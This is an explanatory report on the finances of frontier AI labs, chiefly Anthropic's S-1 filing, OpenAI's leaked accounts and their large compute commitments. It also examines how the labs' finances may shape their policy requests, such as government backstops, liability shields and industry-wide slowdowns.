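# The finances of frontier AI labs and their positions on public policy

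## The companies, their financing and what they ask of government

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which write software, answer questions and do office tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta as the five developers with the most resources. Their main expense is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity, owned or rented, used to train and run models. To pay for it, these companies have raised and spent more money than almost any companies before them. They also ask governments for particular rules and favours. Critics see these policy positions as a by-product of the labs' finances. The labs mainly cite the public interest and the dangers of the technology.

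### Who pays for each lab

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes Claude, have no older business to fund them, so investors and lenders must cover any costs that customers do not. Both companies are therefore exposed to changes in the capital markets, as OpenAI's fundraising in the autumn of 2026 showed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out an initial public offering (IPO) that year, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* described early talks with private investors. In September the company wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, and it cut the request to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion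 at that valuation, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, depended on outside money too until February 2026, when Elon Musk merged it into SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) linked the deal to the growing cost of Musk's plans in AI and space. The lab now has a parent with income of its own. In the third quarter of 2026 SpaceX's connectivity business, mostly the satellite internet service Starlink, made an operating profit of $2.4 billion, against $2.8 billion for the whole company, as Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports. SpaceX also leases computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so part of its AI revenue comes from its own competitors.

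Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta runs its lab in-house. Advertising provides most of the revenue at both companies, and cloud computing is a growing second source at Alphabet. Both are very profitable, yet in the third quarter of 2026 each spent more cash than its business brought in. Alphabet had already raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, including $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. An analyst quoted by Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, described Alphabet as now building with its shareholders' money instead of its own. Meta plans to create a new class of stock to help fund its AI work, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. The distinction between labs that need outside capital and labs that do not is therefore less clear, but it remains.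 Alphabet would still own a very profitable search engine if it stopped building data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business to fall back on.

### Why models cost so much

A lab buys compute to develop models and to run finished models for customers, which engineers call inference. The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for only a minority of research compute. Denain and Wu (2026) show this in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, with evidence from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Before the final run, a lab experiments at various scales to see which ideas work, generates synthetic data (training material produced by models), and trains models that it never releases.

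Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. Of this, $4.1 billion went to research compute, $2.7 billion to compute for customers, and about $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. Compute therefore made up about 70% of spending. These shares are rough because the total was probably too low. Epoch AI's sources pointed to a loss of $5.2 billion, excluding depreciation, but *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the company's own filing later showed an operating loss of more than $8 billion.

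Inference compute costs more as use grows, but revenue grows too. A lab pays for development compute before the model earns anything, and the amount is the same however many people use the model. When a rival releases something better, often within months, the lab has to spend again, usually more than the last time. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI committed to spend roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget.

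### Where the money has come from

Labs without a wealthy parent company have tended to raise money in overlapping stages, starting with venture capital. In a venture round, investment funds buy new shares at a price they negotiate with the company. The company never has to repay them, but each round leaves the earlier owners with a smaller percentage of the company.

Cloud companies followed because they had both the cash and the computers. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. Labs tend to spend much of this money on computing power from the investor. The investor usually has other ties to the lab too, and can be both a sales channel and a competitor. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run, and all three compete with it for users.

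Lenders, unlike shareholders, expect interest and repayment on fixed dates whether or not the next model sells, so companies usually wait to borrow until they have steady revenue or a guarantor. Analysts expect SpaceX's debt to grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. Anthropic has relied heavily on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares.

The last stage of financing is an initial public offering, or IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Before an IPO, an American company must file a disclosure document, the S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. SpaceX went public in June 2026, and Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26. By the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by then and still held $131 billion. Its contracts to buy compute in coming years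 are several times larger than the amount it held.

### How to read the accounts

An income statement starts with revenue, the value of what the company sold in the period, and subtracts costs in stages. Subtracting the cost of revenue, which for a lab is largely inference, leaves gross profit. Epoch AI's sources put Anthropic's gross margin at 40% in 2025, meaning that 40 cents of each dollar of sales remained after the cost of serving the customer. Subtracting research, sales and administrative costs then gives the operating profit or loss. Adjusting that for interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments gives the net profit or loss.

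Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026 show how much these measures can differ. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company made an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion. Its net loss was $80.7 billion. The company also published an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion, which adds back share-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts to the operating result. Each company chooses its own adjustments, so adjusted figures are hard to compare between firms. Share-based pay is also a real cost to existing owners, even if no money changes hands.

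Most of that last figure, $72.4 billion, is a fair-value charge on the convertible notes. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 with the right to take ten shares instead, when each share is worth $10. If the share price then rises to $50, the investor's claim is worth $500. Accountants treat the note as a debt, so the company books a $400 loss, although it pays no cash. Other shareholders bear a cost because the investor gets shares cheaply, but the loss exists only because the company became more valuable. Mowshowitz points out that the noteholders have in effect converted already, which makes the charge a poor guide to whether selling Claude is profitable.

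Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash over those same six months despite the operating loss, partly because pay in shares uses no cash. Alphabet, by contrast, earned a net profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter, but its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion. This is because Alphabet must pay builders and chip suppliers now, while the cost of a new data centre reaches the income statement over several years, as depreciation. Alphabet's capital spending came to 121% of the cash from its operations, and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

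A lab's operating result and cash position matter more for policy questions than its net result, because a lab may report a large net loss without being in financial difficulty, or make a profit and still need to borrow.

### Three requests

Labs lobby on many subjects, from copyright to export controls. Three kinds of request have a close connection to their finances.

Government financial support can take the form of tax credits, loans, or a backstop, which is a government promise to cover debts or losses if a private borrower cannot. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal backstop could help finance chip purchases. After an outcry, she said OpenAI was not seeking one.

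Labs also seek liability shields, which are laws that block, cap or set conditions on lawsuits against a company for harm its product causes. In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would protect frontier developers from liability for certain catastrophic harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Meta's experience with social media shows how much lawsuits can cost. Meta (2026) reports income from operations of $13.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Gerut reports that it would have been $22.9 billion without a settlement with state attorneys general over the safety of young users.

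People in the industry now use "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI, by law or by agreement among labs. Such measures would slow competition. Anthropic wants pacing to cover the whole industry and, as Mowshowitz reads its S-1, will not slow down alone.

Politicians also make demands of the labs, some of which would cost them far more than any subsidy could bring in. In June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national wealth fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on data centres. A lab that lobbies in Washington may be trying to block such measures.

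### From a balance sheet to a policy position

The financial explanation of the labs' politics is that a lab's financial condition creates an incentive, the incentive may shape its position, and money then helps the position prevail. A government backstop for a lab's borrowing is one example. A lab that has promised to buy compute years ahead of the revenue that should pay for it must borrow. Lenders charge less when a government guarantees the debt, so the lab would gain from a guarantee. Its executives may then argue for one, and its lobbyists and campaign donations may help to get it. Each step needs its own evidence, because a lab with large debts may not have asked for help, and a lab that asks and spends heavily on lobbying and donations may still be refused.

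The link between a lab's finances and its policy positions is weakest where the same financial condition creates opposing incentives, most clearly on the pace of AI development. A lab that spends billions to keep up with its rivals would save money if everybody slowed down, but it has also told investors that it will grow very fast and has signed contracts for compute to match. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A slowdown would reduce its research spending but also delay what its investors are funding. The accounts alone do not show which effect is larger.

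Even a plain incentive shows only that a company has an interest in a policy, meaning that it would be better off if the policy took effect. Contracts and accounts are good evidence of an interest, but they don't record the motive, which is the reason the people in charge support the policy. Anthropic's refusal to slow down alone fits two quite different motives. Executives who sincerely fear the technology might refuse because a less careful competitor would take the lead. Executives who care only about market share would also refuse, and they might welcome a joint slowdown that froze their company's position near the top.

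Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives directors room to take positions that cost the company money, but the legal form alone does not establish whether they have done so.

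A company's financial interest in a policy, or its motive for supporting it, does not determine whether the policy is good. A safety rule that burdens smaller competitors may still prevent accidents, and a guarantee that rescues one company's lenders may still help build power stations that a country needs. Sincere people can also ask for bad laws. Debate about the labs often moves from "they would profit" to "they do not mean it", and from there to "it is a bad idea", but neither conclusion follows from the one before. Evidence about motive has to come mainly from conduct, such as whether a company has taken positions against its own interests or changed its positions when its finances changed.

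## Revenue, costs and reported losses

A lab that is short of money has more to gain from government help than one that covers its own costs, and the labs' accounts are the best guide to which labs are short. The most complete figures are Anthropic's, from its S-1 and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added third-quarter results on November 2. For OpenAI, leaked accounts cover 2025. The finances of xAI and Google DeepMind appear only within their parent companies' results.

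### Anthropic's first nine months of 2026

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter analysis of the filing. It reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, attributes 21% of this revenue to subscriptions and 79% to customers who pay per token, a short fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Most of the money comes from businesses. About 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous 12 months, and they accounted for 74% of revenue over that period.

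Costs have risen less steadily than sales. The table draws on Sacra's profile and Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The first-quarter costs and the row for other costs are calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
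| Other operating costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third, and its operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blames compute bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year deals. Sacra puts this short-term compute at $5 billion, about half of the quarter's compute bill. If each dollar of compute had supported as much revenue as in the second quarter, the bill would have been about $1.7 billion lower and Anthropic would have made a profit.

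Anthropic also booked $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches its employees' donations to charity. Without them, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a loss. The adjusted margin, which excludes both these charges and share-based pay, is therefore the better guide to the trend. It fell from 19% to 15%, although adjusted profit rose slightly to roughly $2.5 billion.

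Anthropic's second-quarter profit may overstate its underlying profitability. SpaceX charged Anthropic a reduced rate in May and June, while Anthropic was moving onto SpaceX's Colossus computers, according to the newsletter Analytics Drift. At the full rate of $1.25 billion a month, a discount of about 40% over those two months would have equaled the entire operating profit. Anthropic may have had less capacity to use during the move, so the saving could be smaller. The discount cannot explain most of the improvement since the first quarter, because the adjusted margin was still 15% in the quarter after the discount ended.

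Some commentators doubted that Anthropic had made a profit. In late September the technology writer John Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, dismissed reports of a profit as a product of accounting methods that Anthropic would not define or stand behind in writing. The public S-1 has since resolved much of that objection, because it reports the $974 million as an operating profit before any of the company's own adjustments. The economist Brad DeLong was surprised by the profit but thinks it may well be real and that creative accounting is not the main explanation. He says other companies own the hardware and Anthropic takes the margin.

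That arrangement also explains Anthropic's cash flow. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months, and that it spent only $482 million on equipment and buildings in the first half. Unlike Alphabet, it has mostly not had to pay for data centres up front. Tully notes that Anthropic has now begun to buy some chips itself, so its capital spending is likely to rise.

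Press reports often quote run-rate revenue instead of the figures in the accounts. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. Sacra estimates Anthropic's run-rate at $80 billion at the end of October, while four times its third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion. Both can be right if sales kept growing, but the run-rate calculation assumes the latest month will repeat, and customers who pay by use haven't committed to keep spending. Sacra's estimates also suggest slower growth, rising by about 23% between July and October, whereas quarterly revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third.

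Anthropic's S-1 does not disclose how much the company pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or how much it earns through each of their cloud marketplaces, according to Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that the three also collect a platform fee on top of what they charge for compute. A sale through Amazon could therefore be much less profitable than a direct one, but outsiders cannot check whether it is.

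### Two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic reported $2.08 of revenue for every dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, a measure it calls compute efficiency. By Parekh's account, the company spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

The claim seems to clash with costs in the first half of 2026, which were $2.4 billion for compute to serve customers and $9.7 billion for research. Revenue of $16.3 billion was only about $1.35 for each dollar of the combined $12.1 billion, but nearly $7 for each dollar spent on serving customers.

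Anthropic's measure, as Tully explains it, divides revenue by the company's whole bill for compute and infrastructure, which covers research as well as customers. It counts no other costs and uses neither of the sums above. The bill was $8.945 billion for the first half, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The $9.7 billion for research is larger than that, so it must include researchers' pay and other costs too. The $2.08 result is for Anthropic's best quarter. The same division gives $1.82 for the first half and $1.72 for the third quarter.

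An operating loss is therefore possible at a ratio of two to one. In the third quarter, compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue and everything else cost 45 cents, leaving a loss of 3 cents.

The cost of serving customers affects how much Anthropic gains when existing customers use Claude more. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a margin of 85%, which is consistent with serving costs of $2.4 billion. Epoch AI's sources had put the gross margin at only 40% in 2025. If the $2.4 billion figure is right, about $6.5 billion of first-half compute spending, almost three quarters, went to research and other uses. The split is inexact because a lab can use the same chips for customers and experiments, and must decide how to divide the cost. But it suggests that Anthropic makes a lot of money on each sale and spends about 70% of that money on research.

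### How a rising valuation becomes a loss

The fair-value charges behind Anthropic's huge net losses can reverse when a company's shares fall, as a two-year example shows.

A start-up has 100 shares, each worth $10. An investor lends it $200 and may take 20 shares instead of repayment. During the first year the company makes an operating loss of $5, and new investors agree to pay $40 a share. The 20 shares the lender could take are now worth $800. The company counts the loan as a debt, so it raises the debt from $200 to $800 and books the $600 difference as a loss. It reports a net loss of $605, of which only $5 came from operations.

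In the second year the business does worse than in the first. It makes an operating loss of $50 and its share price falls to $30. This reduces the lender's claim to $600, so the company books a gain of $200 and reports a net profit of $150. If the lender then takes the shares, the debt disappears from the accounts and later changes in the share price no longer affect the company's results. The original shareholders are still worse off, because they now own 100 of the 120 shares and the lender paid $200 for shares worth $600.

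Anthropic's first half of 2026 looks like the first year of this example. Besides the $72.4 billion charge on its notes, Parekh attributes another $8.8 billion to fair-value accounting for agreements to sell such notes. Excluding that $8.8 billion, fair-value charges made up $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter and $94.3 billion of the $104.0 billion net loss over the first nine months. The company reported a net loss of $42 billion for 2025, according to a Reuters report that Gruber quotes.

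Investors, by contrast, record a gain when Anthropic's share price rises. Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic investment by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which quotes Amazon's filing. The higher share price thus caused both Anthropic's large loss and part of Amazon's profit. Neither entry changed how much money Anthropic had available to spend.

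### OpenAI's leaked accounts

According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) compares them with the year before. The remaining costs, calculated by subtraction, are general and administrative.

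| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.58 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

OpenAI's sales exceeded its internal target of $10 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Its gross margin rose from 28% to 43%, and it spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue, down from about $3.40. But every cost grew as well, and research spending alone exceeded revenue by $6 billion. If OpenAI had spent nothing on research in 2025 and had the same sales, it would still have lost about $1.7 billion.

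OpenAI paid Microsoft about $17.2 billion, half of its $34 billion in costs, according to *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* (赵, 2026), a Chinese account of the *Financial Times* report. About $10.6 billion of this fell under research, probably for training models, and about $6 billion under cost of revenue, with small amounts for marketing and administration. Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, paid it $303 million, and SoftBank, another investor, paid it $867 million.

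Reported figures for OpenAI's net loss differ because they come from different lines of its accounts. Before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its investors held convertible interests instead of ordinary shares. As the company's valuation rose, these interests and some warrants produced fair-value losses of $41.5 billion, in the same way as Anthropic's notes. After interest and other items, the group's net loss was $60.4 billion. Accountants assigned about $21.9 billion of that loss to outside holders of stakes within the group, leaving $38.5 billion for OpenAI itself. People familiar with the accounts do not expect the fair-value losses to recur, since the restructuring replaced the convertible interests.

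The same people put the underlying operating loss at about $8 billion. TechSpot describes this as the loss without the restructuring charge and a better picture of the business. But the $20.9 billion operating loss did not include that charge, so removing it cannot reduce the loss to $8 billion. 赵 gives a fuller account, in which the $8 billion figure also excludes pay in shares, compute that OpenAI covered with Microsoft credits, and other non-cash items. These exclusions must total about $13 billion.

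Unlike a fair-value charge, these non-cash costs reflect computing that OpenAI used and work that its employees did. Once the credits run out, OpenAI will have to pay for similar compute in cash. The $8 billion is a rough guide to how much cash the business consumed in 2025, while the $20.9 billion is a better measure of how far its revenue fell short of its costs.

OpenAI is still a private company, so little is known about its results for 2026. A Chinese financial site (赵) reported first-quarter revenue of nearly $5.7 billion, with stalled user growth and continuing deep losses. That was about $1 billion more than Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter, but Anthropic's revenue then more than doubled in three months. OpenAI's user base has since grown, to more than a billion people a week by August according to Sacra. Most of them pay nothing. In June, OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly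 users but only about 50 million subscribers. It must run its models for all its users, and it has begun to test advertising as another source of income.

At its first-quarter rate, OpenAI would bring in about $23 billion this year, less than half of the roughly $50 billion it committed to spend on compute this year. Its revenue has very likely grown since, but it would need to grow very fast to close that gap. The Synthesis AI's *The Margin* cites a Deutsche Bank estimate of $143 billion in cumulative negative free cash flow between 2024 and 2029, apparently for OpenAI. If that is about right, OpenAI will depend on outside money for years, whatever happens to its accounting losses.

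### xAI and Alphabet

Investors see xAI's results only as part of SpaceX's. The company's businesses other than connectivity, including AI, contributed only about $400 million of its operating profit in the third quarter. Parekh, in an earlier issue of *AI* (2026), still credits the AI business with the swing into profit. Both can be true if AI had been losing heavily before.

Much of that AI business is now renting out computers. At the original full rate, Anthropic's contract alone would bring SpaceX $3.75 billion a quarter, and Fried reports that the payments could reach $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX could therefore make a profit on AI by leasing chips to rival labs, whether or not Grok earns back what it costs to develop.

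Alphabet's third-quarter net profit of $26.2 billion was more than one and a half times Anthropic's revenue. Google trains and runs its models on its own chips and in its own data centres, which Sacra thinks can make inference cheaper. It can also build Gemini into products that people already use, such as Search and Android. Alphabet does not publish separate accounts for Google DeepMind, so outsiders cannot tell whether Gemini covers its costs either. That matters less for Alphabet because its search advertising can cover any losses at the lab.

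At the end of June, Anthropic had more cash than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). But almost all of it came from investors. Financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of the year, nearly 30 times as much as operations did.

### Does each model pay for itself?

Supporters of the labs argue that annual accounts make a sound business look bad because they combine the income from one model with the cost of developing the next. They would treat each model as a separate investment. If every model brought in twice its development cost, after the cost of serving customers, but each new model cost four times as much as the last, a lab would report a loss even though every model was profitable. Fourfold growth is roughly Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's annual compute spending.

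| $ billion | Income from the current model | Cost of developing the next one | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0 | 1 (model A) | −1 |
| Year 2 | 2 (model A) | 4 (model B) | −2 |
| Year 3 | 8 (model B) | 16 (model C) | −8 |

Every model brings in twice what it cost to develop, yet the company's losses grow each year. If the company then holds development spending at $16 billion in year 4, when model C brings in $32 billion, it earns a profit of $16 billion. On this argument, the losses are a sign of growth and end when spending levels off.

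Anthropic's figures fit the argument quite well. Its operating costs in 2025 were about $13 billion. In the first half of 2026, if the $2.4 billion is right, it took in nearly $14 billion more than it spent on serving customers. That would be enough to cover the 2025 costs, although some of the models it sold also relied on research from 2026.

OpenAI's figures fit less well. It spent $7.8 billion on research in 2024, and in 2025 its revenue exceeded its cost of revenue by only $5.6 billion, before marketing costs. Some of the 2024 research may have produced revenue after 2025. But at its 2025 gross margin, OpenAI would need about $45 billion in revenue to recover the $19.2 billion it spent on research that year.

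Comparing a model's sales with the cost of its final training run alone gives a large profit, but this is misleading because, as Denain and Wu showed, that run uses only a minority of research compute. The comparisons above include all research costs.

A deeper objection is that a lab cannot keep its income if it skips the next model. A haulage firm may earn a profit on every lorry, but it has to keep replacing lorries to stay in business. Similarly, if a lab's customers leave once a rival has something better, the next model is a cost of keeping them. Unlike a new lorry, that model may also cost several times as much as the one it replaces.

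The argument also holds only if every model succeeds. If model C in the example brought in $8 billion instead of $32 billion, it would lose $8 billion, more than the combined profit of models A and B. By the time the company found out, it would already be paying for model D. Because each model costs more than all the earlier ones combined, the profits from a long run of successes may not cover the loss from one failure.

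Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter, though it still rose by 47%. Mowshowitz links the slower growth partly to a run of Claude models that users disliked, at a time when OpenAI's Astra impressed them. The damage was small, but it suggests that a weaker model can quickly affect sales.

### Falling prices and short leads

The income from a model depends on how long the lab can charge a high price for it. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5, according to Sacra. Customers can therefore switch to a cheaper Anthropic model as well as to a competitor. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, a modest effect compared with the $5.4 billion by which revenue grew.

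Cordle's *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap* argues that high token prices will drive away Anthropic's customers and that low prices will make its revenue collapse. The second claim depends on how much more people use a model when its price falls. An agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, may make many model calls in one job, and lower prices make more such jobs worth doing. In Anthropic's third quarter, prices were lower and revenue was much higher. That is some evidence against Cordle, but new customers and better products also contributed, and demand may not keep responding so strongly.

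Some customers are resisting high bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats a consultant's story of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". The cost is still small for the largest customers. Half of the Fortune 500, the biggest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and Fried reports that they spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. A software start-up whose product constantly calls Claude has much more reason to switch to a cheaper model.

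Such customers have many alternatives. OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively, and many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic, moving work to whichever has the better model for the task. Developers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on one from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Parekh expects OpenAI to use Anthropic's newly published margins to set its own prices, and higher margins give a rival more room to undercut Anthropic.

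It is unclear how quickly this competition will hurt the labs. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note by a firm that analyses private companies, estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, has a half-life of six to 12 months. It argues that customers stay longer, because changing suppliers is costly and open-weight models lack the integration and support that large businesses want. But Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, a maker of legal software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. A few such moves could hurt Anthropic, since its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue.

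Copying may further shorten the time a lab stays ahead of its competitors. Anthropic estimated that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its terms or usage policies. Some experts think much of this revenue came from distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If so, part of Anthropic's revenue came from customers building cheaper substitutes for its product.

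### Can a lab stop spending on research?

Without $9.7 billion of research spending, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $9 billion in the first half of 2026 instead of a loss. The profit would probably not last. PitchBook estimates that Anthropic's models would fall behind within a year or so, and most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by use. Anthropic does not predict an early end to the spending. Nolan quotes a warning in its S-1 that "our losses will continue" as the company invests in growth.

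A lab can become profitable without stopping research if its revenue grows faster than its research spending. This is how Anthropic reduced its compute spending from $2.51 to 48 cents per dollar of revenue, and why its margin has improved so much since 2025. The trend can reverse, as it did in the third quarter, when the figure rose to 58 cents. Parekh notes that the company expects its revenue growth to slow, perhaps significantly. Growth in research spending would then have to slow too for the margin to hold, which may be difficult because a lab has little control over how much its rivals spend.

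If all the leading labs cut research together, none of them would fall behind the others. Their costs would drop, but their prices might drop too, because developers of cheaper models could catch up once the leading models stopped improving. A joint slowdown would be most profitable for the leaders if it also held back the companies behind them.

A lab that wanted to cut back alone might not save much at first either. Anthropic must pay for most of its contracted compute even if the compute goes unused. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these bills would reduce its margins if demand slowed.

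## Long-term computing commitments against uncertain revenue

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy compute in the future, and the buyer often has to pay even if it doesn't use the compute. Anthropic's commitments and leases had reached about $895.4 billion by early November 2026, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Customer contracts covered only $10.8 billion of future revenue in June, as Kahn reports, and $13.8 billion in September. Many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

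### What the contracts require

In its largest cloud contracts, Anthropic promises to spend a minimum amount over several years. The Google and Amazon contracts include a true-up, which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum.

The table combines terms from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

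| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 121.3 | 2026 to 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | 2026 to 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | 2026 to 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | 2026 to 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

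The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, or about $34 billion a year on average.

Anthropic also leases chips and data centres. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic rents the computers inside. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. The plan would make Anthropic less dependent on cloud companies that compete with it and that may keep scarce chips for their own models.

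Published totals for Anthropic differ because they include different commitments. In October Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud compute, including the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX, which Anthropic may never have to pay. The November total adds leases, some for sites not yet open, and contracts signed in October. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), about $213.8 billion of that total comes from agreements that a party can terminate or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier obtaining finance or permits. Only $4.3 billion of this amount falls due in the first year, so these terms give Anthropic little short-term relief. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of likely payments with no fixed price.

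### SpaceX and the price of short notice

Anthropic turned to SpaceX in May 2026 because it needed compute immediately. Most of the capacity it had ordered elsewhere was not due until late 2026 or early 2027, according to the technology site VentureBeat, while SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis had more capacity than Grok's users needed. Anthropic rented all of it, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) gives the original terms as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or more than $40 billion in total.

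Further deals raised the maximum to $120.5 billion by October. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should be in December. Neither side can cancel until the agreements' initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, the last agreement would end around the start of July. Even if Anthropic paid the full rate from October 2026, those nine months would cost about $28 billion, less than a quarter of the maximum.

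SpaceX can cancel on the same terms. It might do so if it wanted the chips for Grok or found a customer willing to pay more. Anthropic would then have three months to replace a large part of its computing capacity.

Short-term compute usually costs more because the supplier takes more of the risk. A supplier with a ten-year contract can borrow against the promised income and knows who will pay for the chips as they age. A supplier that rents chips out for a few months at a time must charge enough to cover periods when they sit idle. A lab that needs compute quickly also has few sellers to choose from, which tends to raise the price.

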